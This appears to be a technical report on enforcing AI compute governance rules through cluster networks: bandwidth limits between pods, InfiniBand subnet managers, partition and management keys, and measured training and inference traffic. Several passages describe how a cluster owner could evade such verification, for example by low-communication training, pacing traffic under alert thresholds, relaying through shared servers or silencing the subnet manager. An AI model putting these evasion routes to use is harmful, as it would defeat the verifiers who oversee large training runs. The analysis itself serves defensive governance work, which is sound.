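# Enforcing rules on AI compute inside the cluster network: switches and subnet managers compared with server adapters

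## The network inside an AI cluster and the rules that could be enforced there

An AI cluster is a group of servers that work together on one computation, most often training a large model. Each server holds several accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and a network connects the servers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results as they work. Some researchers have therefore proposed enforcing rules on AI through the network. For example, a government or a treaty body could limit how many accelerators may train one model together, and the network devices could enforce that limit.

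The owner runs the cluster and must obey the rule, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether it does. A verifier could rely on the fabric, meaning the switches and links that join the servers, or on the adapter, the device in each server that connects it to the fabric. Both already have security features, but designers built them to protect an owner from its tenants, the customers who rent the servers. Protecting a verifier from an owner is a different job because the owner normally holds the passwords and keys the features depend on.

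### The path of a block of gradient data

In data parallelism, a common way to divide training, several groups of accelerators hold identical copies of a model and work on different portions of the data. At the end of a step, each copy has produced a gradient, which contains a number for each model parameter giving the direction and size of its next change. The copies have to stay identical, so the accelerators perform an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and returns the sum to all of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at the Allen Institute for AI that synchronises gradients this way once per step. Suppose one accelerator has to send a 100-megabyte block of its gradient to another.

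If the two sit in the same server, the block travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between accelerators, and never reaches the cluster network. In the Allen Institute's cluster, NVLink joins the eight accelerators in a server. Newer machines extend it to a whole rack. The GB300 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators through 18 NVLink switch chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on racks of this type. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each accelerator had 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second to the network between racks. Each accelerator could therefore send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, eighteen times the 50 available to the network. The block would take about a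 ninth of a millisecond over NVLink and two milliseconds over the network, before any queuing.

Developers plan around this gap. Tao and colleagues keep the traffic that recurs at every layer of the model inside the eight-accelerator NVLink group and send the once-per-step gradient exchange over the slower network. Reflection likewise kept its most frequent exchanges inside the rack during pretraining. Seventy-two accelerators can cooperate at full speed without sending any packets over the slower network, so no device on that network can count or restrain what happens within a group of that size or smaller.

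If the receiving accelerator is in another server, outside the NVLink group, the block first crosses PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server, to reach the adapter. Using remote direct memory access (RDMA), the adapter reads the block directly from the accelerator's memory, and the adapter at the far end writes it directly into the receiving accelerator's memory. The main processor may still prepare the transfer, though newer software lets the accelerator do that too. Either way, the data bypasses the server's operating system, so an ordinary software firewall running there would not be able to inspect it.

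Adapters differ in how much they can do. A plain network card does little more than move data. A SuperNIC carries traffic between accelerators at high speed, usually without a general-purpose operating system. A data processing unit (DPU) has its own processors and operating system and can run independently of the server's main system, so it is the obvious place to run a check that the server's user should not be able to switch off.

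The adapter cuts the block into some 25,000 packets of four kilobytes each and sends them to a leaf switch, the kind that connects directly to servers. An October 2025 white paper from Cisco, the network equipment maker, describes a design for 512 accelerators with 64 servers, eight leaf switches and four spine switches, which connect the leaf switches to one another. The first port of every server connects to the first leaf switch, the second port to the second, and so on. A block sent from the first accelerator of one server to the first accelerator of another therefore passes through a single leaf switch. Only a block bound for a differently numbered port has to pass through a spine switch and a second leaf switch. Engineers choose this layout to keep traffic off the spine, so a check that ran only in the spine switches would miss much of the traffic it was meant to inspect.

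Larger clusters add more tiers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster with rack switches, cluster switches that join the racks of a zone, and aggregator switches that join zones and then whole buildings into a single fabric. The links between zones have a bit over a third of the capacity available within a zone. Owners already accept slower links between large groups of accelerators to save money, so a regulator's limit would have to be far tighter to interfere with training.

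A switch forwards each packet by its destination address. The end devices handle the training job, the all-reduce and the RDMA operation, and Cisco stresses that the network has no information about them. A switch can count packets and bytes and record where they go, but someone would have to infer whether they hold gradients.

Besides the back-end network between accelerators, the servers also connect to other networks. Cisco lists a front-end network for outside users, a storage network for training data and saved models, and a management network. These are generally slower for sending gradients, but a determined owner could use them to evade a rule that covers only the back-end network.

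### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Either InfiniBand or Ethernet can carry the block between servers. InfiniBand is a dedicated standard with its own adapters, links and switches, and it has RDMA built in. A central program called the subnet manager gives every port in an InfiniBand network its address and sets every route. Ethernet, the usual standard in data centres, carries RDMA through RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). The second version of RoCE wraps each RDMA message in the same UDP and IP headers that internet traffic uses. As *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes, standard tools can then inspect the packets, which may help a verifier who wants to record traffic with its own equipment.

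The Ethernet standard has no counterpart to the subnet manager. Owners configure the switches with a vendor's management product or their own software, and the switches usually compute routes among themselves. A rule that depends on a central program admitting each port therefore suits InfiniBand well but is a poor fit for Ethernet.

Large clusters use both InfiniBand and Ethernet, so a rule written for InfiniBand alone would leave out some of the biggest ones. NVIDIA's reference design for its DGX SuperPOD clusters lists both at 800 gigabits per second. The Allen Institute's cluster runs on InfiniBand, while Reflection's cluster and the 100,000-accelerator cluster that spans several buildings run on RoCE. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) calls RoCE the dominant transport in Ethernet-based AI clusters.

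### What a network rule could do

The mildest rule is to count the accelerators on a network, which a switch does in practice by counting ports. The Allen Institute's and Reflection's clusters have one network port per accelerator, so the two counts match, but an owner could build a cluster differently. For example, a rack could join 72 accelerators by NVLink and connect them to the fabric through a few adapters. The verifier would then need to know what is behind each port, and a switch alone cannot provide that information.

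A cap goes further and refuses service beyond a set number. Capping how many partners each accelerator may exchange data with does not limit the size of the cluster, because accelerators can perform an all-reduce in a ring, each sending to one neighbour and receiving from another. Ten thousand accelerators can complete the operation this way with only two partners each. To limit cluster size, the cap has to apply to everything an accelerator can reach, directly or through relays.

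An interconnect limit restricts the data rate between groups of accelerators, called pods, without limiting the number of accelerators. Links within a pod stay fast, but links out of it are slow enough to hinder a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, like this option because it needs no access to the owner's code. If the links out of a pod can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but are too slow for gradients, the verifier does not need to know what the accelerators are computing. They think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. Where to set it depends on how much traffic training and inference each need.

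Last, a device could record traffic without restricting it. This requires the least from the hardware, since switches and adapters already keep counters for the owner's maintenance. But it would only reveal violations afterwards, if the record survives, and would not block them. NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand mentions a key that can restrict who may reset such counters, but in an ordinary cluster the owner's management system holds that key.

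### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

These ideas come from the debate on export controls for AI chips. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, asked for comment on restricting communication between chips outside an authorised pod. In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues developed this into the "fixed set", in which a selected number of preauthorised chips communicate at high bandwidth with each other and at low bandwidth with everything else.

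Later writers have used the term loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses it for both a cap on bandwidth and a cap on the number of communicating accelerators, and suggests that a regulator could begin with a simple measure such as requiring low-throughput cables. This could be deployed quickly, but an owner could also undo it quickly by changing the cables.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs for restricting which chips can communicate. In the fixed set, a manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each to connect only with the others in it. A hardware root of trust, a protected component that vouches for the rest of the chip, guards this arrangement, and the chips stop working if someone alters their firmware or attaches more chips. The "adjustable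 cap" has no predetermined pod. Every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip also enforces a cap on how many others it may communicate with, which only a trusted party such as a regulator can raise. The chips check the cap periodically and reduce their communication if the regulator lowers it.

The adjustable cap is better at handling breakdowns, which are routine at this scale. Reflection's pretraining run on 6,144 accelerators had to recover from interruptions 103 times in about three weeks, and the company kept two of the eighteen servers in each rack out of the main job, partly as spares. A pod that shuts down whenever a new part appears would be hard to run under those conditions. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open how an owner could replace broken hardware securely. But the adjustable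 cap adds a channel for changing the number, and an attacker could try to forge a message on it. As worded, it also limits each chip's partners, so it would need a further check against the ring.

Under both designs, an owner could split a training run between two supposedly separate groups and compromise only a few devices to pass averaged gradients between them. How hard it is to cheat then depends on the weakest few devices at the boundary, however well the rest resist tampering.

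Neither design is in use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and found that no bandwidth restriction enforced for governance exists yet. He rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits imposed through external infrastructure as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. This is a good reason to look at switches and adapters, which an owner can buy or reconfigure without waiting for a new generation of accelerators.

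### Three cases of owner and tenant

How well any of this works depends on who is trying to defeat it.

A cooperative owner wants to show that it follows the rule, so the verifier has to check for mistakes, such as a wrongly cabled rack or an out-of-date inventory. The owner's management software can supply most of the evidence.

An honest owner may have a hostile tenant who rents whole servers, has administrator rights on them, and wants to reach accelerators it has not paid for or is not allowed to combine. Vendors have built their defences for this situation. NVIDIA's guide describes firmware that stops a rented server from sending the packets that the subnet manager uses to control the network, and a file that lists which device belongs on which switch port. The cloud provider has to maintain that file, and an administrator decides which servers may communicate with each other. A verifier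 can build on these measures as long as the provider is honest.

The hardest case is an owner that wants to break the rule. It can log in to every switch as administrator, edit the file, install other firmware, or swap one device for another. Scher and Thiergart assume such an opponent, a well-resourced state that has signed an agreement and intends to evade it. A feature that stops a hostile tenant may offer no protection here, because it ultimately depends on the administrator's good faith.

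### Where to enforce

O'Gara and colleagues consider which component should enforce the rules but do not settle on one. Management software is the easiest choice when the cluster's owner cooperates, since it already has detailed information about the cluster. But they doubt that a regulator could mandate such software without leaving easy ways to tamper with it or bypass it. Clusters also mix equipment and management tools from different suppliers, and a rule written into one product would not carry over to the others.

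The alternative is to put the check into individual pieces of equipment and their firmware, but these have limited information about the cluster. Network adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and a server's main processor has information about its own connections but may have none about the cluster as a whole. A leaf switch can report that 64 of its ports are live, but not whether the spine switches above it lead to 500 accelerators or 50,000. Something has to combine the local reports, and in today's clusters that is the management software, which an owner could alter.

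One way around this, in their view, is to have the accelerators encrypt everything they send, so that nobody has to trust the switches carrying the traffic. Limiting who receives the keys would then limit the size of a cluster. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already has encryption hardware for its PCIe connection, but encrypting NVLink traffic the same way would probably need additional circuits, so this approach would depend on the chip makers.

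O'Gara and colleagues list where best to enforce rules as an open research question, and give management software, network switches and individual AI chips as examples. Their examples do not include the adapter, although it sits between the accelerator and the fabric and, if it is a DPU, has its own computer that could run a check.

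## Choosing the rule: how much traffic separates training from inference

An interconnect limit works only if training needs far more traffic between pods than inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Ordinary training does, because the copies of the model must combine their gradients at every step to stay identical. During inference, the parameters stay fixed. Each copy receives a request as tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and replies with more tokens. Its answer does not depend on any other copy, so a hundred copies can serve a hundred groups of users without exchanging anything.

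Training and inference traffic look much more alike inside a single copy of a model. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the owner splits it across dozens or even a few hundred, which constantly exchange intermediate results during both training and inference. The limit therefore has to apply to traffic entering and leaving a pod large enough to hold a whole copy.

### The arithmetic for a 671-billion-parameter model

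Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient is 1.342 terabytes, which each copy of the model has to send and receive at every training step. They assume a step takes on the order of ten seconds, so training needs about 134 gigabytes per second in each direction.

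The inference estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, roughly the most that current hardware achieves with this model. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 accelerators needs 10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes per second. Training needs about 95,000 times as much.

If a network device holds the pod to the proposed cap of 1 MB/s in each direction, sending one gradient would take about 15.5 days. At 400 gigabits per second per accelerator, the speed of Reflection's cluster, the same pod could send it in about 0.4 seconds. No owner could complete a training run of thousands of steps under that cap by ordinary means.

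The cap is also slightly too low for the inference it should permit, because a pod at full throughput needs 1.4 MB/s. These are rough estimates, but a verifier could raise the cap to 2 MB/s and each exchange would still take almost eight days.

### The two-server experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 accelerators. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers, without InfiniBand or RDMA. The accelerators in each server communicated over PCIe because the machines had no NVLink. A small program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. The graphs show five-minute averages of about 20 readings each.

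For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps, and then a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Some of this traffic was parameters rather than gradients, because the software had spread each model across both servers.

The inference tests used one model that wrote text, one that made images and one that made five-second videos. Text generation produced about 10 KB/s of traffic. Image generation produced bursts of around 700 KB/s, and video generation produced less because each video took so long to compute. All three stayed below 1 MB/s once the models had loaded.

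The gap would be narrower in production than in the text result, because the servers received only one request every two seconds. Even at that rate, the gap for image generation was smaller, at a factor of about 3,000 to 4,000.

They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method in which each group of accelerators trains alone for many steps before exchanging results. Each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic, previously steady, now came in spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s with long gaps between them, but an alert for sustained bursts above 1 MB/s still flagged the run.

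But no one tried to hide the run's spikes. The only other volume alert fires when servers exchange more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, so an owner who spread the same 100 gigabytes over a little more than 50 hours would trigger neither alert. At this small scale, that owner could look less suspicious than a server generating images nonstop at 700 KB/s, which would send 2.5 gigabytes in an hour and set off the hourly alert. A hard cap of 1 MB/s would stretch the 10-terabyte run's traffic to about 116 days, but it would let the DiLoCo run's traffic through in 28 hours.

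The cluster was also far from realistic, with four accelerators and models that fitted on one or two of them. A production service may split one model across many servers in several ways at once. The monitor covered the main Ethernet adapter and PCIe but no management network. A workload could also send its traffic between readings, although it would eventually show up in the hourly total.

More seriously, the monitoring software ran on servers the owner controlled. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and suggest hardware attestation as a stronger basis, in which the device signs a statement about what it is running. Amodo's separate prototype moves the limiter into DPUs.

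Loading a model also breaks the limit. At the same precision, the parameters are as large as the gradient, so loading DeepSeek-R1 through a 1 MB/s link would also take 15.5 days. Two proposed solutions are to allow rare bursts or to send the parameters through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check them first. Loading mostly moves data one way, which helps distinguish it from a gradient exchange.

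The measurements did not cover reinforcement learning or LoRA, and either could weaken the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, so much of the computing is inference. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, judges this work easier to spread out than pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The pods making the attempts periodically need updated parameters, so it matters how often the verifier permits loading. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the parameters, so less data has to be exchanged. A rule based on these measurements therefore covers full pretraining but could miss a dangerous improvement to an existing model.

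### A limit of one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart had proposed a tighter limit of one megabit per second between pods (125 KB/s, an eighth of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap). They based it on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100 accelerators per copy of the model. They kept 128 as the pod size because inference also runs more efficiently at about that size. Links inside the pod would run at 400 gigabits per second or more.

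Their calculation has the same form as the one above. Exchanging a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they use Meta's figure of 5,000 tokens per second for reading prompts on 16 accelerators. Scaled up to 128 accelerators, at 17 bits per token, this gives 85 KB/s into the pod. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much inbound traffic. Writing answers is slower than reading prompts and needs about 17 KB/s out of the pod, so they suggest a separate limit for each direction.

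They assume that an owner could narrow that gap by compressing each exchange a hundredfold and making exchanges a hundred times less often. The pod would then send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To make even this run about a hundred times slower, they set the limit near 125 KB/s, which still leaves room for the 85 KB/s of inference traffic.

An owner might also try pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers of one model in different pods. The pods pass along activations, the intermediate values computed for each token, instead of gradients for the whole model. This narrows the gap between training and inference traffic, but by the paper's estimate training would still need at least a thousand times as much. In its example, each token has 5,000 activations of 16 bits, so a 125 KB/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250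 per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

Under this limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch with a slow setting and a fast one, which might be available once every 48 hours. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the switch's position, and a metal enclosure around each pod could block hidden radio links. The interval matters because the owner could also use the fast setting to exchange gradients. In 48 hours a pod could complete nearly 28,000 steps of 6.2 seconds, far more than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiment. But 500 steps take only 52 minutes, so allowing fast loading every hour would make low-communication training workable.

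The inference side of the calculation is out of date. Meta's figure works out to about 310 tokens per second per accelerator, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 10,000 for a different model on newer hardware. Their 72-accelerator pod would need eleven times the one-megabit limit, and the image workload would also exceed it. Scher and Thiergart anticipated the problem with images and suggested allowing them only on certain pods under closer oversight. For text, they estimate that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each. At one bit per token, the 72-accelerator pod would need 90 KB/s, which is within the limit.

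### Training with less communication

Low-communication methods save traffic in two ways. In DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends the change in its parameters, so exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts average traffic a hundredfold. The pod can also compress the change by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest values. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and compression discards information. In the studies Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a 150-million-parameter model performed about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges, while a 1.1-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500.

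More recently, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched the benchmark performance of ordinary training on larger models, with up to nine billion parameters. They divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one fragment per step while training continues. The resulting traffic is steadier and lower than the large spikes in the two-server experiment, so an alert tuned to spikes would be less useful.

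They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a five-billion-parameter model. With eight data centres and one-second steps, ordinary training needed 391 gigabits per second to keep the accelerators computing 99% of the time. Their method needed 3.8, or 0.94 with each number shortened from 16 bits to four. In the least demanding case, with two data centres, five-second steps and accelerators computing only half the time, 30 megabits per second was enough. That is thirty times Scher and Thiergart's limit, for a model less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard's (2026) summary for Google DeepMind, describes a real test in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

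Shortening the numbers to two bits or one bit badly damaged the model, but this does not set a firm lower bound. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which sends only 1 to 3% of the values at two bits each. On models of up to two billion parameters, it reached a lower final loss (a measure of prediction error) than DiLoCo with complete updates. SparseLoCo stores whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next update, so the information is delayed rather than lost.

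*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 accelerators, and they exchanged updates every 30 steps, or about every 20 minutes. The model scored close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests, higher on some and lower on others, after training on about half as many tokens. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the model was well short of the frontier.

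They report compression of more than 146 times. Their settings give that ratio against 32-bit numbers, so against the two-byte gradients used above it is about 73. Each participant uploads about 2 gigabytes per exchange, which averages only 1.6 MB/s. This is uncomfortably close to the 1.4 MB/s of a busy inference pod. (The paper gives an average exchange time of 70 seconds on uploads of at most 110 megabits per second, but 2 gigabytes would take more than twice as long at that speed.)

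Downloads are much larger, because every participant needs the updates of up to 19 others, or about 38 gigabytes per exchange. Adding the updates together on a central machine first might not help much, since participants select different values and the sum leaves out far fewer. With incoming traffic capped at 1 MB/s, each exchange would take more than ten hours to download after only 20 minutes of computing, making the run about thirty times slower. A verifier should therefore cap traffic in both directions, even though the uploads look harmless.

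The largest model in these tests had 107 billion parameters. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a team partly trained it on 20 servers with a method called DiLoCoX, limiting traffic between the servers to one gigabit per second. The team called the drop in quality negligible, but the model's loss was 4.20, substantially higher than the 3.90 for ordinary all-reduce. The run also used a thousand times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart would allow.

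Applying Covenant's savings to DeepSeek-R1 would cut training's outgoing traffic from 134 GB/s to about 61 MB/s, roughly 40 times what inference needs. The ten-thousandfold saving that Scher and Thiergart assume would cut it to 13 MB/s, about nine times what inference needs. A cap set exactly at the inference requirement would then slow training by a factor of between nine and forty, short of the hundredfold slowdown they wanted. If tokens can be compressed to one bit each, the verifier could lower the cap to 90 KB/s, which would slow training by a factor of about 150 even with the ten-thousandfold saving.

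This weakening affects any network limit, wherever the verifier enforces it, because a switch and an adapter would count the same bytes. The limit can still make cheating more expensive. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds in simulations that a large distributed run becomes more expensive as bandwidth falls, and treats pretraining as the hardest phase to distribute. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that its developers will gather enough computing power this decade. That doubt doesn't apply to the owner of a large cluster divided into pods, who already has the computing power.

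For a verifier who wants to prevent large pretraining runs, the most defensible rule is a hard cap on traffic into and out of each pod, based on the measured needs of its inference service. The rule would also require loading to be infrequent and supervised. The verifier would have to review the cap as inference speeds up and training methods improve. An alert could supplement the cap, but it should track total traffic over hours or days as well as short bursts.

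### What each rule requires the device to know

Enforcing an interconnect limit requires measuring only the volume of traffic, so the owner can encrypt everything and still comply. To determine which model a pod is running, a verifier would also need the content of the traffic, which network taps can copy for inspection. Rules about the size or membership of a cluster require knowing what is connected, which cannot be determined from the bytes on a link. The table compares these requirements, including those of the fixed set, the preauthorised group of chips with fast links only among themselves.

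| Rule | Bytes per link | Number of endpoints | Identity of endpoints | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the accelerators | No | Yes | Yes, if one port may serve several accelerators | No |
| Cap the size of a cluster | No | Yes, including those reached through relays | Yes, to prevent double counting and substitution | No |
| Fixed set | Yes, on links leaving the set | Only when setting it up | Yes | No |
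| Interconnect limit between pods | Yes, in each direction | Yes, to confirm the pod size | Only which pod each port belongs to | No |
| Interconnect limit with fast model loading | Yes, with the time of each burst | Yes, to confirm the pod size | Yes, for the server that sends the model | Yes, if the verifier must confirm what was loaded |
| Record traffic for later review | Yes, over time | No | Only which link each record describes | No |
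| Permit only approved models | No | No | Yes, to link the traffic to a pod | Yes |

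## Admitting ports through the InfiniBand subnet manager

On an InfiniBand network, no port can carry data until the subnet manager finds and configures it, so a verifier could check the size or membership of a cluster at that point.

The subnet manager runs on a server or a switch. Every InfiniBand subnet, a set of adapters and switches that share one address space, needs at least one subnet manager, according to linux-rdma's *OpenSM README*. OpenSM is an open-source subnet manager. NVIDIA's management software, UFM (Unified Fabric Manager), includes a subnet manager with the same name and configuration file, so OpenSM's public code is a reasonable guide to both.

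### From a plugged-in cable to an active port

When a technician plugs in a server, its adapter and the leaf switch establish a physical link. The port then enters the Initialize state. There it can send only flow-control packets and subnet management packets (SMPs), according to Misguided Engineering's *Fabric Initialization*, an unsigned technical guide. Subnet managers use SMPs to query and configure devices.

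*Subnet Management (SM) and Subnet Adminstration (SA) in OpenFabrics* (2013), by Rosenstock, who maintained OpenSM at the time, describes two ways the manager can detect the new link. The switch may alert the manager, or the manager may find the change during a light sweep, a regular check of every switch for ports that have changed state. Either event triggers a heavy sweep, in which the manager rediscovers the whole network.

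During a heavy sweep, the manager sends SMPs outward from switch to switch. The new port has no address yet, so each packet carries a list of the switch ports to pass through. The adapter replies with its type, its number of ports and its GUID (globally unique identifier), a 64-bit number that identifies the device or port. OpenSM's source code, in a copy hosted by the Linux distribution CentOS, shows what the manager does next:

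1. It checks for another subnet manager with a stronger claim to run the network, and hands over or waits if it finds one.
2. It writes partition keys, which determine which other ports the new port may communicate with.
3. It assigns local addresses, first to its own port and then to the rest.
4. It calculates routes and writes them into the switches' forwarding tables.
5. It moves the port to a state called Armed, in which the port is ready but not yet carrying data.
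6. It moves the port to Active, and the server can start sending data.

The manager then logs each new port's GUID, addresses and name. If any setting fails to reach its device, the manager runs another heavy sweep.

### Refusing a port

The subnet manager can first refuse a port right after discovery, when it has the port's GUID but has not configured it. NVIDIA's static topology file, which lists the device expected on each switch port, already makes this possible. Each entry gives the switch and its port, the expected device's GUID, port number and type, and whether the link should be on. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, if the manager discovers a device that is not in the file, it alerts UFM and leaves the device unconfigured.

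The refused port stays in the Initialize state. A link leaves that state only when the subnet manager moves it to Armed, according to the error guide from iPXE, a maker of network boot software. The port has no local address and the switches have no route to it, so it cannot exchange gradients. An administrator could mistake the refusal for a fault, because NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Related Troubleshooting* gives a missing subnet manager as the likely cause of a port stuck in this state.

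However, the refused port can still send subnet management packets (SMPs), which are exempt from partition checks. Unless other protections are on, a refused server could try to act as a subnet manager and reconfigure its neighbours. Two refused servers might also try to pass data to each other inside SMPs, although the channel that carries them may drop packets and would be poorly suited to bulk transfers. NVIDIA's SMP firewall addresses both problems by using the adapter's firmware to stop the server from sending or receiving SMPs.

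The manager could instead make the port Active but keep it out of the partition used for training. The port would then belong only to the default partition, through which managers reach every device. If it is a limited member there, it can exchange data only with full members, and only the managers should be full members. This lets the owner keep monitoring the server. But if the owner made one ordinary server a full member of the default partition, that server could relay data among all the refused ports.

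| How the manager refuses the port | What the port can still exchange |
|---|---|
| Disables the link | Nothing |
| Leaves the port in Initialize | Flow-control packets, and SMPs unless the SMP firewall is on |
| Makes it Active, but only as a limited member of the default partition | Management traffic, and data with any full member of that partition |

### Partition keys

A partition key (P_Key) separates tenants who share a network. Every data packet carries this 16-bit value. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one bit gives the membership type. Two ports can communicate if they belong to the same partition and at least one of them is a full member.

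The subnet manager writes each port's permitted P_Keys into a table on the adapter, and the adapter discards packets whose key does not match. The leaf switch can make the same check on the port that leads to the server, which is useful when an attacker controls the server because the switch's check does not depend on the adapter. The switch's check is optional, and OpenSM has a start-up setting that turns it off.

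Coulter (2014), in *L M N O P Keys*, describes a test of partitions at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The test cluster had eight compute servers, divided equally between two partitions, and four servers that connected to outside storage. When she queried the subnet manager for paths, it returned one between two compute servers in the same partition but none between the partitions.

The four storage servers belonged to both partitions. This is a sensible way to share storage, but it would undermine a cap on partition size, because a server in both could relay gradients between them.

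### Management keys

Partitions are secure only if the tables that define them are protected. The management key (M_Key) prevents anyone but the subnet manager from rewriting those tables. Once a port has an M_Key, it drops any request to change its settings without the correct key.

Los Alamos adopted M_Keys to protect its network from its own users. Software that sped up operations such as the all-reduce required giving ordinary users permission to send management packets. With that permission, any user could have flooded the network, disabled ports (including the subnet manager's own) or started a rival subnet manager. The laboratory's sample configuration gives every port the same M_Key.

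If all devices share one M_Key, an attacker who obtains it from any of them can reconfigure them all. NVIDIA's subnet manager can instead give each port its own M_Key, computed by hashing the port's GUID with a secret value from the configuration file, according to NVIDIA's *Security Features*. A tenant who discovers one port's key then cannot use it on another. But GUIDs are not secret, so anyone who can read the configuration file could calculate every key made this way.

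M_Key protection is off by default, and administrators choose its level. At level 0, anyone can read a port's settings, including the key. Level 1 hides the key but leaves the other settings readable, and at level 2 the port rejects even read requests that lack the key.

NVIDIA states that its InfiniBand keys are "access tokens" and play no part in cryptographic operations. A device compares the key in a message with the key in its memory. The hash makes each port's key different but does not change how the port checks it. Someone who recorded a management packet could therefore copy its M_Key and use it until the subnet manager changed it.

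M_Keys have a serious limitation for a verifier, because a key shows only that the sender has the right number, which the manager, an administrator and an intruder might all have. A digital signature would let a device confirm that the verifier had approved a command, without letting the device or the owner forge a signature.

### Master and standby managers

Several subnet managers can run on one subnet, but only the master configures it. The others stand by in case the master fails. The manager with the highest priority setting becomes the master, and if two have the same priority, the one with the lower GUID is chosen. An attacker could exploit this by starting a manager with a very high priority.

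The SM_Key protects against that attack. All legitimate managers share this value, and UFM ignores and logs any manager that presents a different one. An administrator can also list the GUIDs of permitted managers, so the master ignores takeover requests from others. NVIDIA intends this list mainly to keep such requests from overwhelming the master.

A regulator who wanted these protections would have to require particular software and settings, not just InfiniBand. O'Reilly's *Many Issues Are Outside the Scope of the Specification*, an extract from a reference book, lists manager priority, the use of SM_Keys and the failover procedure among the matters the standard leaves open.

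### NVIDIA's recommended settings

NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends protections for networks with several tenants. SHARP, which performs the additions in an all-reduce inside the switches, has its own key.

| Protection | Recommended setting | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Default partition | Limited membership for all servers | Tenants using the default partition to reach each other |
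| M_Key | One per port, protection level 2, 60-second lease | A server changing a port's settings |
| Key updates | Every 24 hours | Reuse of a stolen key |
| SM_Key | A random value | A rogue manager becoming the master |
| Permitted managers | A list of GUIDs, or none besides the master | Takeover requests from unknown managers |
| SMP firewall | On for every server that does not run a manager | A server sending management packets |
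| Static topology file | An additional layer of defence | A device giving a false GUID or type |

The M_Key lease allows recovery from a failed manager. When a device receives a wrong key, it alerts the manager and waits. If the manager does not respond within 60 seconds, the device drops its protection so that another manager can take over. An attacker who can silence the manager for a minute can exploit this. A lease of zero never expires, which would suit a verifier better, but it would lock out a replacement manager that lacks the keys.

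### Oracle's cloud deployment

Oracle used most of these protections when it added InfiniBand clusters of GB200 accelerators to its cloud. Its customers rent whole servers, so it had to plan for hostile tenants. On its older Ethernet clusters, a server had to authenticate through the 802.1X standard before the switch gave it access. InfiniBand has no equivalent, and its subnet manager has to communicate with each adapter over the same network it protects.

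Oracle gives each customer's cluster its own partition key (P_Key). When Oracle assigns a server to a customer, its control software adds the GUIDs of the server's adapters to the customer's partition, then removes them when the rental ends. The software regularly compares the subnet manager's settings with its own records. Both the adapters and the leaf switches enforce the partitions, and the adapters accept only signed firmware.

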